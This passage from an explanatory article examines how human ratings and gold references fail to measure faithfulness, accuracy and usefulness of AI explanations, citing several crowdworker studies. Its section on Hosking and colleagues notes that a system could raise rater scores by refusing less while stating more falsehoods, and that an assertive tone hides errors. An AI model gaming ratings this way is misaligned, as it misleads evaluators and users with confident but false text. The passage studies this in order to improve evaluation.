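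The test is also harder to run when the model's output is open-ended. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that people can't list every output that would fit an explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the model's real output with fake outputs and asking people to use the explanation to pick out the real one.

### Errors that barely lower the score

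Raters can in principle see factual errors, but they may overlook them or give them little weight. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both possibilities in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. Their first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four language models and the rest reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error. Another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

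The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Part of this difference may be noise, because raters agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Even so, a system could plausibly raise its average score by refusing less often while making more false statements.

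The reference texts were not a reliable standard of accuracy. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of them, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the models' texts, depending on the model.

### A confident tone hides errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors in the 1,500 texts collected. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, that contained a factual error.

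| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite order. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers would have judged the assertive tone the most accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone, so the differences they found between tones could be due to chance. They also knew what the experiment was testing. But neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

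The instructions told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done so thoroughly. They were paid £0.60 per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two texts for several types of error. The researchers also used the most common answer among the raters of each text, so an error that only one person noticed usually disappeared from the results.

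Specialists may catch more errors than laypeople. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

Whether a larger panel would catch an error that three people miss depends on how likely each person is to notice it. The table gives the chance that a majority notices the error, assuming that raters work independently.

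| Chance that one rater notices | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |

Adding raters helps if most people would notice the error, but if most would miss it, adding raters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Average ratings have a similar problem, because adding raters cancels out their individual errors but not an error they all share. If a confident tone raises everyone's score by half a star, the average will be half a star too high whether there are three raters or three hundred. With more raters, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, and agreement may look excellent because everyone is making the same mistake.

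One remedy is to flag a text if any rater marks an error, instead of requiring a majority. If nine raters each have a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 87% of the time. This also produces more false alarms, so a specialist should check the flagged texts. The remedy still fails if no rater has the knowledge needed to recognize the error.

A better remedy is to have specialists divide a random sample of explanations into separate statements and check each one against sources. The sample should include explanations that raters liked, because unnoticed errors matter most in these. The researcher can also plant known errors in some explanations and count how many the ordinary raters find. If they find only 3 of 20, a low error rate in the main study is very weak evidence that the explanations are accurate.

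### Explanations that help a model

Even a faithful and accurate explanation may be useless. Kunz and colleagues compared ratings with usefulness for two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other also trained to judge the answer. Three of the researchers rated the models' explanations of ECQA answer options. To measure usefulness, they had another language model, BERT, use the explanations to classify each option as correct or incorrect.

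| Explanations given to BERT | Rated as valid reasoning | BERT's score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.378 |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 28.5% | 0.631 |
| GPT-2, explanations and answers | 10.7% | 0.634 |
| ECQA's own | 49.0% | 0.906 |

F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. In each row, BERT had trained on explanations from the same source. Raters accepted the reasoning in the second row nearly three times as often as in the third, but BERT did equally well with both.

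The researchers suggest that false or irrelevant text can still contain clues for a model. In one example, the question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, and the option to reject was "painful memories". The first version of GPT-2 explained, sensibly, that painful memories are not a feeling. The second wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed "is called a bad person". This is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" may have helped BERT find a better answer.

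The result shows that an explanation's usefulness depends on the user. A person would probably find the second explanation useless, so human ratings could still predict how useful an explanation is to people. On e-SNLI, BERT did worse with either version's explanations (0.861) than with none (0.898), although raters judged most of them valid.

### Explanations that help people

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested usefulness on people. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a machine-written explanation and answered again. The researchers counted an explanation as useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right.

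| Result | StrategyQA | OBQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after the explanation | 35.0% | 54.9% |

The last row includes both people the explanation didn't help and people it misled, so the table cannot show how often explanations did harm. The useful share may also be slightly too high, because some people might have corrected their answer on a second try without an explanation.

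Similarity to a gold explanation was almost unrelated to usefulness. Explanations on StrategyQA were also judged on eight qualities, such as grammar, factuality and new information, but no single quality or pair of qualities was enough to predict whether an explanation would help.

An explanation can also pass a usefulness test despite a factual error. One StrategyQA question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of Black American writers and artists in the early 20th century. An explanation that dated the movement to the late 1600s counted as useful because it led people to the correct answer of "yes". Researchers therefore need to check facts separately.

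### A fact-checking experiment with four conditions

A fact-checking experiment in *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) compared generated explanations with reference explanations and with no explanation. Crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false under one of four conditions. The generated explanations came from E-BART, a model that reads evidence about a claim, gives a verdict and explains it. For example, in response to the claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, it pointed out that she had written four books. The reference explanations, or ground truth, came from the dataset.

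Ten workers judged each claim. The last column roughly estimates the majority's accuracy, assuming that every judgment was equally likely to be right and that workers' mistakes were unrelated.

| Explanation shown | Single judgments correct | Majority of ten correct | Majority expected with unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| Generated | 73% | 90% | 93% |
| Ground truth | 64% | 65% | 81% |
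| Both | 64% | 71% | 81% |

Workers did best with the generated explanation, which also reduced the number of times they accepted a false claim, from 122 to 93. They did worse with the ground-truth explanation than with none. Workers who saw both explanations also chose which was more informative, and Soprano reports that they favored the generated ones. A pairwise comparison would therefore have picked the more useful text, but would not have shown that the ground-truth explanation was worse than none.

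The ground-truth row also shows shared error. Pooling ten judgments raised accuracy by only one point, but it could have risen by about 17 points if the workers' mistakes had been unrelated. The majority was wrong on roughly a third of the claims. The explanations may have misled workers on the same claims, although some claims may have been hard for everyone.

The accuracy figures come from pilot data, so the results need confirmation. The thesis reports significant differences between some conditions, including the last two, but single judgments were equally accurate in those two, so its statistical tests must have measured something other than accuracy. The claims may also have differed between conditions, because Soprano replaced some claims whose two explanations were identical.

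### Designing a test of usefulness

A study of usefulness should randomly assign people to at least three groups. One does the task unaided, another sees only the model's answer, and a third sees the model's answer and explanation. Without the answer-only group, the researcher can't tell whether people learned from the explanation or just copied the answer. A fourth group could see the answer with a gold explanation, to show how much a good human explanation helps.

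An evaluation should report results separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. An overall average can hide this.

| Model's answer | Share of questions | People alone | People with answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
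| Right | 90% | 70% correct | 90% correct |
| Wrong | 10% | 70% correct | 40% correct |
| All questions | 100% | 70% correct | 85% correct |

The explanations appear to help overall, but they make people much worse at catching the model's mistakes. This may be acceptable for trivia, but in medicine those mistakes could matter more than the average benefit.

Participants can also rate each explanation after completing the task, so the researcher can check whether the highly rated explanations were the ones that helped. The table lists the test to add for each gap.

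| Gap | Why ratings miss it | Why comparison with a gold reference misses it | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Raters see the explanation but not what produced the answer | The reference explains why the answer is right, not why the model chose it | People predict the model's answers to new questions, with and without its explanation |
| Undetected errors | Raters can all miss the same error, especially in a confident text | The reference may contain errors too, and the better text may still be wrong | Specialists check a random sample against sources, one statement at a time |
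| Usefulness | Raters can only guess whether an explanation would help | A text can beat a reference that helps nobody | People do the task unaided, with the model's answer, or with its answer and explanation |
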